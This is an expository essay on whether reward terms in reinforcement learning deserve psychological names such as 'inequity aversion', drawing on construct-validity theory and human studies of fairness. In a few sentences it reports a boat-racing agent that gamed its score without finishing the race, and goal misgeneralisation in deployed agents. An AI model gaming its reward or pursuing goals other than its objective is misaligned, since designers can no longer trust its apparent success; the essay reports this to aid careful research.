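# Construct-validity standards for giving a reward term a psychological name

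## Why does the name of a reward term need evidence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time, with distant rewards usually counting for less than near ones. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes an observation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The rule is hard to work out from the network's weights, so researchers mostly find out what an agent has learned by watching it run.

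The reward normally comes from the task and is called the extrinsic reward. In a video game about gathering apples, each apple might give a reward of 1. Researchers can add a number of their own to this reward. The extra term, often called "intrinsic reward", exists only to steer learning. The learning algorithm uses the sum without distinguishing between its parts.

Many of these added terms have names from psychology. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) listed "curiosity" and "fear" among the techniques with such names. More recent examples are guilt in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) and "empathetic influence" in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). Inequity aversion, roughly the dislike of having less or more than others, is a good case to examine because its formula came from research on people.

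In all these cases the researcher can choose the name when writing down the formula, before any agent has learned anything. At that point the name is at best a prediction of what an agent will do, and somebody still has to check it.

### The formula

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share and punish in some laboratory games and behave selfishly in others. They proposed that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they will give up some material payoff to move towards a more equitable outcome. For two players with payoffs $x_i$ and $x_j$, the utility of player $i$ is

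$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

If player $i$ has less, the gap counts against $i$ with weight alpha (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and if $i$ has more, it counts with weight beta (advantageous inequity aversion). Fehr and Schmidt assumed that beta is at least 0, less than 1, and never larger than alpha. They found a beta of 1 very implausible because a person with that value would throw away a dollar just to shrink a lead. They put no upper limit on alpha.

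Suppose two players hold 6 and 2 apples, alpha is 5 and beta is 0.05. The richer player's utility is 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.8, and the poorer player's is 2 − 5 × 4 = −18. The same four-apple gap lowers the richer player's utility by 0.2 and the poorer player's by 20.

With these weights, if the richer player hands over one apple, the split becomes 5 and 3 and the giver's utility drops to 4.9, so a player who maximises this formula keeps the apples. Giving breaks even at a beta of 0.5. The poorer player gains utility by giving up one apple to destroy more than 1.2 of the other's.

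With $N$ players, each player compares itself with every other and averages the penalties:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0).$$

Dividing by $N-1$ keeps the weight of the comparison from growing with the size of the group.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) turned this description of people into a training signal in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They gave it to agents in apple-gathering games and reported more cooperation in some of the games. They tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with the values 5 and 0.05.

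One obstacle was timing. Fehr and Schmidt's players receive their payoffs once, at the end. An agent in a video game eats an apple now and another agent eats one four steps later, and a comparison of rewards step by step would register an inequality both times, although each agent has had one apple. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared smoothed rewards, that is, decaying running sums of what each agent has earned so far. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, restate the construction cleanly. The smoothed reward of agent $i$ at time $t$ is

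$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is the extrinsic reward, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $\lambda$ sets how fast the past fades. The agent trains on

$$\hat r_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\Big[\alpha \max(0,\, e_j^t - e_i^t) + \beta \max(0,\, e_i^t - e_j^t)\Big].$$

Suppose $\gamma\lambda$ = 0.95. When the first agent eats an apple, its running sum rises to 1, then decays to about 0.81 over the next four steps. The second agent then eats an apple, and its sum rises to 1. The gap between the two sums is about 0.19, whereas the gap between the agents' rewards at that step is 1.

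Smoothing also changes what the weights mean. An apple gives its reward of 1 once, but it stays in the running sum, so the penalty applies again at every step. At a decay of 0.95, the apple contributes 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 and so on, about 20 in total. Ignoring the discount and the end of the game, an agent with a beta of 0.05 that stays ahead of all the others therefore loses about 0.05 × 20 = 1, the apple's entire reward. In the original formula, that would take a beta of 1, the value Fehr and Schmidt excluded for people. The same beta of 0.05 can therefore mean near indifference to a lead in the original formula and an implausibly strong aversion to it in the smoothed version, even though both versions have the same name.

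### Three things the name may describe

"Inequity-averse agent" may refer to the formula, to the trained policy, or to the human trait. The formula is a line of arithmetic in the training code. The trained policy is the rule for choosing actions that training produces. Nobody observes the trait directly, so economists infer it from a pattern in people's choices. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct. Evidence about one of these three is not enough to draw conclusions about the other two.

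A reward term can be implemented without producing the policy that its name suggests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a simple example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the in-game score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the layout of the targets let the agent score highly without finishing. That agent at least did well on its reward. Policies can also diverge from the training objective itself, a problem that researchers call goal misgeneralisation and that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as deployed agents pursuing goals at odds with those the objective encodes.

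Demir and colleagues found a case in which the inequity term, exactly as printed above, produced behaviour that does not fit its name. They used Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only where enough neighbouring apples remain, and made each apple worth 0.5 to half of the agents and 1.5 to the other half. Under the inequity term, the low-reward agents fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving, while the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Standing still while others eat does not narrow the gap, and nobody who watched these agents without seeing the code would call them averse to inequity.

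Inferring the formula from the policy is no safer. Mohamed and colleagues compare three social reward terms. Their "empathetic influence" term rewards an agent more when the others' average outcome rises. The "social value orientation" term weights the agent's own outcome and the others' average in a fixed ratio. Only the inequity term responds to differences between agents. They note that all three kinds of preference increase cooperation. Someone who sees an agent clean a polluted river so that apples can grow for everyone therefore cannot tell from the cleaning alone whether the agent learned to do so from a penalty for inequity or from a bonus for others' gains.

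A good fit between the formula and some behaviour does not establish the trait either. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates an alpha and a beta from language models' offers and refusals in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of a sum and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The formula summarised the models' choices, and the exercise did not train them on an inequity penalty. Any responder that refuses low offers will yield an alpha, whatever its reason. The paper gives typical human values as 0.6 to 1.0 for alpha and 0.2 to 0.3 for beta. Hughes and colleagues used an alpha of 5 and a beta of 0.05, both well outside these ranges. That is fine as engineering, but it means their numbers are settings that worked, not estimates of anything in people.

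Fehr and Schmidt cite a study in which subjects ranked pairs of payoffs to themselves and another person, and gave lower rankings to outcomes that left them with less than the other person. This is a reason to think that the formula captures something about human choices, but it has no bearing on what a neural network does after training on the formula.

### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticized names of this kind in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, calling them "wishful mnemonics". His targets were labels such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. The label "UNDERSTAND" describes what the programmer hopes the code will do. Until somebody shows that the code does it, using the name assumes the conclusion, and may well mislead the programmer most of all. McDermott proposed calling the code "G0034" instead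 and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

Replacing a reward term's psychological name with an arbitrary label shows which claims depend on the name. A paper that renames its inequity term G0034 can still report that agents trained with it gather more apples. But the explanation that the agents cooperate because they are averse to inequity becomes "because we trained them with G0034", and any further step clearly needs an argument.

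Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the complaint to modern machine learning. One example is the word "learning". A person who has learned something can usually apply it in a new setting, while getting programs to do so is a whole subfield of machine learning. Mitchell argues that such words, even when meant only as shorthand among people who know better, can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. Mitchell also applies the complaint to the names of tests. Researchers name a benchmark "reading comprehension" after the skill they hope it measures, and when a program beats the human score, headlines announce that computers read better than people.

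Lipton and Steinhardt described the same mechanism as a "suggestive definition", a technical term whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. They did not want to ban such terms, but they worried partly that later authors must either repeat a misleading word or confuse readers by replacing it. Later authors already face this choice with "inequity aversion". *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares a new method with a baseline of "inequity aversion (IA) agents".

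Harm to the public is one possible reason to require evidence for a reward term's name, though the evidence of such harm is thinner than critics tend to assume. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from people who had read several pages about AI, some in human-like wording and some in neutral wording. With the study's two technologies pooled, twelve of thirteen measures of opinion favoured no difference between the wordings, and the thirteenth was inconclusive. A packet of warnings about AI did move opinions in a single sitting, so the method could detect a change. The study does not rule out slower effects. It also concerned lay readers' general views of AI, whereas the worry about reward terms concerns researchers who use a name to predict what an agent will do in a new setting.

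### What the name adds

"Inequity" means unfairness, but the formula measures difference. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that people judge fairness against a reference outcome, and that finding this reference is an empirical matter. They considered an equal split a natural choice in the laboratory because subjects arrive as equals and get their roles by lot. Outside such conditions, the assumption needs a new defence. Demir and colleagues give an example with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays loyal, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. With the weights above, and years in prison counted as negative payoffs, the betrayer scores −15, two thirds of it from the penalty for having less, and the betrayed partner receives a small penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues suggest thinking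 of the two penalties colloquially as "reductionist models" of envy and guilt, which would mean that the betrayed partner feels guilty.

A reader is also likely to suppose that an inequity-averse agent notices how others are doing, but Hughes and colleagues gave every agent every player's smoothed reward at each step. Mohamed and colleagues object on psychological grounds that people have to work out another's situation from what they can see. Fehr and Schmidt also left intentions out of the formula to keep it tractable, though they accepted that intentions matter. People may well mind a small share more when somebody meant them to have it.

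People also expect a trait to carry over into new situations. The penalty applies only during training, and the trained policy may or may not compare shares in an unfamiliar game.

Hughes and colleagues hedged their talk of guilt when they introduced it, but their discussion section refers to "our guilty agents". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this pattern "glosslighting": using a technical term in a way that draws on its everyday meaning while keeping a narrow definition to fall back on. They add that this can happen without any intent to deceive, and nothing suggests intent here. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is less concerned about such words and compares them to "horsepower", which makes nobody think a car contains a horse. "Inequity-averse" differs from "horsepower" because people do draw predictions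 from its everyday meaning. They expect the agent to turn down a lopsided offer, or give something up to even out a split, in games it has never played. Those predictions could be right, but the formula alone cannot show that, so which observations of a trained agent would justify the name?

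## How does a psychological measure earn its name?

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. A questionnaire gives each person a score and its developer calls the score "anxiety" or "dominance", but nobody can observe the trait directly to check. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what developers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

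### When no criterion is good enough

One older way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester already cared about. If scores on a test with wooden blocks predict which applicants will do a job well, the employer need not ask what the test measures. Another way was to show that the questions were a fair sample of the material the test was meant to cover, as in a vocabulary test.

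Neither method works if no outcome and no set of questions fully defines the quality. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are showing "compulsive rigidity". One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good, or as poor, a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the researcher has no special reason to judge the test by the psychiatrist's rating. Any better standard used to judge the psychiatrist would need to be justified in turn.

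An increase in cooperation is not enough to justify calling a reward term "inequity aversion", even though it is easy to count, because several differently named reward terms produce it. An even split of apples at the end of a game is not enough either, since agents that ignore each other can finish with equal shares when apples are plentiful.

A poor criterion can still be a place to start. People first judged temperature by touch. Then they found that a column of mercury rose roughly as things felt hotter, that observers agreed on its height, and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expands. People had first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with touch, but by then touch was a minor and unreliable sign of temperature.

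### The anxiety example

Cronbach and Meehl use a hypothetical test, X, to show how such evidence builds up. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) If the developer claims only that X predicts sweating in this situation, the correlation is enough evidence. But if the developer claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could also mean that X measures academic aspiration, since students who care about their grades will also sweat at this news.

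In further studies, X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the student's thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Average scores fall in the expected order across four groups: patients with an anxiety state, patients with reactive depression, "normal" people and psychopathic personalities. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates .60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction is not specific to one exam.

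None of these numbers is impressive alone, because a correlation of .50 means that two measures share a quarter of their variation. But the ratings, the shocks and the questionnaire have little in common apart from anxiety, so their agreement is hard to explain another way. Agreement between different measures that should reflect the same construct is called convergent evidence.

It does not yet rule out aspiration, since ambitious students might be tense as well. For that, Cronbach and Meehl turn to results near zero. X has negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation. A measure of academic aspiration ought to be related to at least some of these, so they consider it fairly safe to reject that reading. This is discriminant evidence, a divergence between measures that should reflect different constructs. (A later tool, the multitrait-multimethod matrix,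 lays out both kinds in one table.)

Their conclusion holds only if the current theory of anxiety can account for the correlations that appeared and does not predict any where none appeared. If the theory held that anxiety is much more common in one social class, the lack of a correlation between X and class would count against X.

### The nomological network

The theory therefore has to be definite enough to make predictions. Cronbach and Meehl describe it as a nomological network, from the Greek word for law, and give six principles:

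1. To make clear what something is means to set out the laws in which it occurs. The interlocking system of these laws is the network.
2. A law may connect observable things with each other, a construct with something observable, or one construct with another. It may hold always or only with some probability.
3. A construct is admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve things that people can observe.
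4. Learning more about a construct means adding to its network or making parts of it more definite.
5. An addition is justified if it leads to laws that observation confirms, or if fewer laws can then predict the same observations. When observations do not fit, scientists have some freedom in choosing what to change.
6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room, although they cannot use the same instrument for both.

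On this view, Fehr and Schmidt's formula is one part of the network for inequity aversion and does not define the construct by itself. Refusing a small share and giving away part of a large one look like opposite behaviours, and only a theory connects them. The sixth principle explains how both could be signs of the same trait.

Cronbach and Meehl say that nobody can claim construct validation without contact with observations and "explicit, public steps of inference". This is their reply to the worry that a flexible enough theory could justify any name. A developer has to write down what the construct is, what it predicts and why, so that others can reject a particular step. For example, if one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does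 not.

The same could easily happen with inequity aversion, because unequal outcomes are not always unfair. If a paper does not say whether its agents are supposed to dislike inequality or unfairness, it cannot validate the name for every reader.

### Kinds of evidence

A simple way to check a measure is to compare groups that should score differently on it. Cronbach and Meehl recount that Thurstone and Chave tested their scale of attitudes to the church on church members and on people who did not go to church. If the two groups had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the scale. A near-perfect result can also be a bad sign. An item on an intelligence test that correlates .95 with age among schoolchildren is probably measuring age. For an inequity term, the obvious comparison is between agents trained with and without it, but a test that always tells them apart may be detecting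 a side effect of the term, such as slower movement.

Researchers can also look at how the parts of a test relate to one another. If dominance is a general tendency, answers to different questions about dominance should correlate. But such correlations can mislead. An analysis of one reasoning test found that a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true" strongly influenced the scores, whatever the question. Similarly, an agent that rejects every offer would look averse to inequity if the test contained only unequal offers.

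Experiments that try to change the score are more powerful than repeating the test. If coaching improves a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the test is responding to intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure of that functioning. The psychologist Porteus found that patients who had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness.

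Watching how people arrive at their answers also helps. Low scores on a mathematics test mean something different if most of the errors come from misreading the questions.

The variety of the evidence matters as much as the amount. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a personality scale developed using hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. In later studies, Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and high school students whose classmates thought them irresponsible scored higher than those thought responsible. Professional actors also scored high, as clinicians would have predicted. Careless hunters and Broadway actors are hard to cover in one short description, but people who knew the theory could guess these results. When successful predictions are this diverse, an equally good rival explanation is less likely. By the same reasoning,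 ten variants of an apple-gathering game may well add less support for "inequity aversion" than one bargaining game.

### Checking the formula itself

Analyzing how a test is scored can show that its name is unjustified, even without new data. Many studies had measured "empathy" by asking a judge to observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl report a mathematical analysis by Cronbach, which showed that the scores depend on several attributes of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone. Researchers therefore could not treat the scores as evidence that the judge could interpret cues from particular people.

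An invented example shows how this can happen. Four people answer a question on a seven-point scale with 4, 5, 5 and 6. One judge pays no attention to any of them and predicts 5 every time, for a total error of 2. Another judge correctly notices who is higher and who is lower but places everyone two points too low, predicting 2, 3, 3 and 4, for a total error of 8. If a smaller error counts as more empathy, the judge who ignored everyone is rated as more empathetic.

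A reward term is also a formula, so the same kind of check is possible. Consider Fehr and Schmidt's formula for a player who has less than everyone else. Every gap is then a disadvantage, and the inequity part of the formula reduces to

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}(x_j - x_i) = \alpha x_i - \alpha \bar{x}_{-i},$$

where $\bar{x}_{-i}$ is the average payoff of the other players. The first piece is simply a bonus for the player's own payoff. With an alpha of 5, each apple is worth 5 more than usual. If an agent can do nothing about what the others collect, this bonus is the only piece that its actions can affect, and it may learn to gather faster without ever looking at the others.

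For a player who has more than everyone else, the inequity part becomes $-\beta x_i + \beta \bar{x}_{-i}$. The first term penalizes the player's own payoff, and the second rewards the others' average payoff. A designer could have used the second term alone and called it altruism.

An agent that stays at the bottom or the top has the same incentives under the inequity formula as under a term that does not depend on who is ahead. The formula differs from such a term because its weights switch when players overtake one another. Good behaviour by an agent that was always ahead is therefore weak evidence that the term deserves its name, though this does not prove that trained agents fail to compare.

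### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction does not by itself show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is mistaken, or the experiment was a bad test of the prediction.

Demir and colleagues saw agents stop moving once they had fallen behind, which can be interpreted in three ways. The reward term may not have produced inequity aversion, the theory may need revising to include withdrawal as part of how inequity aversion shows itself, or the game may have given the poorer agents too few ways to narrow the gap. The last two interpretations are legitimate, but a researcher who changes the theory has to test the new version on fresh data, and one who blames the experiment has to run a better one. Otherwise any behaviour could count as inequity aversion after the fact. Meanwhile, for people who want to use a test,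 Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test.

### Tests, interpretations and uses

Later writers disagreed about what evidence validates. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people base on them, rather than to the test. His best argument is that the same scores can support one conclusion but not another, so calling the test itself valid or invalid would hide that difference. If a test of subject knowledge requires a lot of reading, for example, poor readers' scores will understate their knowledge. But the reading demand is relevant if the scores are used to predict performance in work that needs both knowledge and reading.

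Messick used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including that of groups and objects, so his account is not limited to people taking written tests. He also named two common faults in measures. Construct underrepresentation means that a measure leaves out part of the construct, as a test of inequity aversion would if it measured only reactions to having less than others. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, an agent that navigates badly may fail to deliver an apple to a poorer neighbour, and its low score for sharing would then reflect its poor navigation.

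Messick argues that a measure's label also needs defending, because it can carry unspoken value judgements. "Inequity-averse" sounds like praise, but under the formula a poorer player can gain by giving something up to destroy a richer player's apples, which many people would call spite.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this approach into a procedure. The researcher writes out the argument from the observed responses to the conclusion, then examines each inference and assumption. Kane counts an interpretation as valid when it is clear and supported by appropriate evidence, so a modest claim needs only modest evidence. For example, some training runs are enough to support the claim that agents trained with a reward term gathered more apples in Harvest, but the claim that these agents are averse to inequity needs far more evidence.

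Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for using it. Separating these concerns seems right for reward terms, because an engineer's reasons for using an inequity term don't depend on its name.

### Must the trait exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden raised a more radical objection in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this view, researchers should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores, and evidence about how it relates to other attributes is secondary.

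Borsboom (2003), in the doctoral dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that if validity is only a match between a theoretical network and a pattern of correlations, a test could validly measure people's attitude to nuclear energy even if attitudes did not exist. Borsboom cannot see how a test could measure something that does not exist. The networks in psychology are also too loose to pick out one construct. Many things are positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour, and most of them are not intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl had admitted that their networks were sketchy and concluded that the meaning of constructs was still vague. Borsboom concludes that the network alone cannot fix what a test measures. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* also moves away from nomological networks and proposes that researchers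 evaluate theories by how well they explain.

Borsboom points out that height and weight correlate about .80 in the general population, but a scale doesn't measure height. This refutes the idea that a high correlation is enough to make one thing a measure of another. It is a weaker objection to Cronbach and Meehl, who also wanted discriminant evidence and experiments. A person who eats less for a few months loses weight but stays the same height, and a nomological network that included this fact would distinguish height from weight.

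Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their test scores. This is weaker than claiming that a person's intelligence causes that person's score.

### Which account suits a reward term?

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the three accounts as standards for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text. Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute rather than to behave as reasoning people do. Research on the inner workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben considers it too restrictive to stop using words like "reasoning" altogether,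 since they help people describe and predict what models do. Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of whether a construct exists, but it gives little help in working out what the construct is.

That leaves the network. Freiesleben wants researchers to draw it up before they design any test, then build tests of narrow tasks, combine these into a score for the capability and check whether the scores are related as the network predicts. In the paper's example, a model's reasoning score should rise with its score for working memory and be independent of its score for emotional intelligence. If the results disagree with the network, researchers have to revise the tests or the network, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. (Whether a network from research on people is the right one for machines is a further question.)

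Freiesleben also answers the complaint that networks are too loose by pointing out that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas giving a model more tasks is easy. This is only partly true of reward-trained agents. A language model can read a description of almost any game, but an agent that learned from images of an apple field cannot respond to a bargaining offer until someone builds the offer into a game it can see and act in. These agents are ideal subjects in another respect, because a researcher can reset them between tests. Borsboom recalls a lecturer who introduced the standard theory of test scores by announcing that he would brainwash people between tests. A researcher can do this to a trained policy by reloading its saved copy.

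The designer of an inequity term sets alpha and beta directly, whereas nobody knows how to turn up a language model's "reasoning" by a chosen amount and leave everything else alone. Borsboom describes this kind of control as the strongest possible evidence of validity. To show how far psychology is from having it, he gives the example of a Mr Brown. An experimenter would have to shift Mr Brown's attitude to the United Nations just enough to move his expected score on one question from .90 to .92. With an inequity term, an experimenter could train groups of agents with alphas of 0, 1, 2.5 and 5, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agents refuse small shares more often as alpha rises.

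If they do, differences in alpha cause differences in behaviour. This partly meets the causal requirement, and it is the kind of claim about differences that Borsboom defends. Alpha also certainly exists, since it is a number in the training code.

But alpha is a property of the training, and the name is meant to describe the agent. A higher alpha could change behaviour without making the policy sensitive to who has more. It makes the penalties larger, which can affect learning whatever the penalties are for, and it increases the bonus for an agent's own apples whenever the agent is behind. To find out whether alpha changes behaviour by making the agent compare earnings, researchers also have to vary what the agent sees of the others' earnings.

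Part of Freiesleben's case against the causal account does not carry over to reward terms. The case for the network does, because being able to set alpha is of little use without knowing what it should change. Raising alpha from 0 to 5 will change many things about an agent, including how fast it moves and where it waits. Before the experiment, someone has to say which choices should change with alpha, which with beta, and which with neither.

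## What does inequity aversion predict in people?

Psychologists and economists have derived and tested many predictions about how inequity aversion affects people's behavior, and these predictions provide a first version of that list. The researchers started from two different ideas of what an inequity is.

### Equity and equality

The older idea comes from Adams, a psychologist at General Electric who wanted to explain discontent over pay. In *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963), he separated what people put into an exchange, such as effort, training and seniority, from what they get out of it, such as pay and status. Adams proposed that people feel inequity when their inputs and outcomes are out of line with those of somebody they compare themselves with, usually a co-worker. For example, there is inequity when two workers earn the same and one works much harder, but not when one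 makes a great effort for high pay and the other makes little effort for low pay.

Adams describes a study by the sociologist Homans of two groups of clerks at a utilities company. The ledger clerks had more seniority, experience and responsibility than the cash posters, but both groups earned the same weekly wage. The ledger clerks thought they should get a few dollars more. Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares only payoffs, so equal wages give a penalty of zero. A raise for the ledger clerks would have settled their complaint but created an inequity under the formula.

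People can also disagree about what counts as an input. At a Paris bank, clerks born in the city resented earning the same as colleagues from the provinces because they thought a Parisian upbringing deserved extra pay. The bank knew where its clerks came from but did not consider it relevant to their pay.

In one experiment, Adams and a colleague hired 22 students to interview the public for $3.50 an hour. They told half the students that their training didn't justify such high pay, and told the other half that they were fully qualified. The students who felt overpaid completed 0.27 interviews a minute, and the others completed 0.19. The overpaid students may have worked faster because they feared for their jobs, but another researcher found a similar difference when students posted their work to another city and believed their employer would never see it.

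Adams then made a riskier prediction. Students who felt overpaid for each interview, rather than for each hour, should do fewer interviews, because every extra one would add to the overpayment. They did 0.15 interviews a minute, against 0.20 for students who did not feel overpaid. In a follow-up with 28 students, those who felt overpaid per interview again did fewer interviews, and wrote down more of what people told them (70 words per interview against 45).

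These groups were small, with nine students in each for the comparison of hourly pay and piecework. Being told that they are unqualified could also make people try harder, but that does not explain as easily why they would work faster when paid by the hour and slower when paid by the interview. This reversal is therefore the best evidence for the theory. Everybody within each comparison had the same rate of pay, so a formula that contains only payoffs would not predict a difference between the two groups.

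Fehr and Schmidt's laboratory subjects had no such inputs to compare, so most of the evidence below is about aversion to inequality among people who have no claim to more than an equal share.

### Deriving the thresholds

Fehr and Schmidt required beta, the weight on having more than others, to be at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than alpha, the weight on having less. They believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make beta negative, but left them out because such people hardly change the outcomes of the games they studied.

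In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers the responder a share $s$ of a sum of 1. For an offer below one half, a responder who accepts ends up behind by $1-2s$, so accepting is worth

$$s - \alpha(1-2s),$$

and refusing, which leaves both with nothing, is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses whenever

$$s < \frac{\alpha}{1+2\alpha}.$$

An alpha of 1/3 gives a threshold of 0.2, an alpha of 1 gives 1/3, and an alpha of 4 gives 0.44. The threshold stays below one half however large alpha becomes.

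Beta does not affect the responder's decision. Suppose the proposer offers 90% of the sum. Accepting is worth $0.9 - 0.8\beta$, which is positive for every beta below 1. Rejecting would remove the gap only by leaving both players with nothing, which is worse for the responder than the gap. So even somebody who strongly dislikes being ahead should accept.

In the dictator game the second player has no say. The dictator gives away a share $s$ of up to one half and gets

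$$(1-s) - \beta(1-2s) = (1-\beta) + (2\beta-1)s.$$

If beta is above one half, the dictator's utility rises with each penny given, up to an equal split, so the dictator should give exactly half. If beta is below one half, utility falls with each penny given, and the dictator should give nothing. The dictator is indifferent only if beta is exactly one half.

A proposer's offer in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret, because it depends on what the proposer expects. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an alpha of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A completely selfish proposer who knows this distribution and offers almost nothing has a 30% chance of keeping nearly everything, for an expected payoff of 0.30 of the money. Offering a quarter raises the chance of acceptance to 60% and the expected payoff to 0.45. Offering a third gives 0.60, and offering four ninths gives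 0.56. The selfish proposer should therefore offer a third, so a fairly generous offer may show only that the proposer fears a refusal.

### How the predictions fare

The refusal of low offers is among the most reliable findings in experimental economics. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, roughly 60 to 80% of offers were between 0.4 and 0.5 of the sum, only 3% were below 0.2, and responders often refused the low ones. The pattern held when Indonesian subjects bargained over about three months' income. Both an altruist and someone who only wanted money would accept any positive offer.

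The formula failed to predict how people play the dictator game. In one well-known experiment, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half, and the remaining 60% gave something in between, which the formula allows only for people whose beta is exactly one half. Fehr and Schmidt wrote that the data "clearly refuted" the prediction. They proposed a curved penalty for being ahead, so that a large lead hurts more per dollar than a small one. This would explain the intermediate gifts, but they proposed it after seeing the data.

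In a market where nine proposers compete to have one responder accept their offer, the formula predicts that the responder will end up with everything, whatever the players' alphas and betas. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each does better by outbidding the others. Experiments in four countries reached this outcome within about six rounds. The formula therefore explains how people who care about equality could behave like people who don't. But selfish players would do the same, so the results are not evidence that anyone in those markets was averse to inequity.

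### The dispute over the numbers

Fehr and Schmidt chose their distribution of alphas and betas to fit the ultimatum game, then concluded that it also roughly fitted behaviour in markets and in games where players contribute to a common fund.

Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, attacked both this argument and its presentation. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the inequity aversion literature as a case study of how the field could raise its standards. They complained, among other things, that ultimatum data cannot determine the distribution, that the fit to the common-fund games depends on the choice of experiments, and that Fehr and Schmidt used a different distribution in later papers.

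Fehr and Schmidt (2009) pointed out in their reply, *On Inequity Aversion*, that they had called the exercise a "rather crude" first test and had never claimed to find the only distribution that fits. They also objected to their critics' alternative, in which people bring various social norms into the laboratory and the framing of the experiment triggers one of them. They argued that such an account can explain any result unless it includes a theory of which norm applies when. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered in a short rejoinder that neither reply had disputed any of their facts, and that the data still did not support the claims made for the theory.

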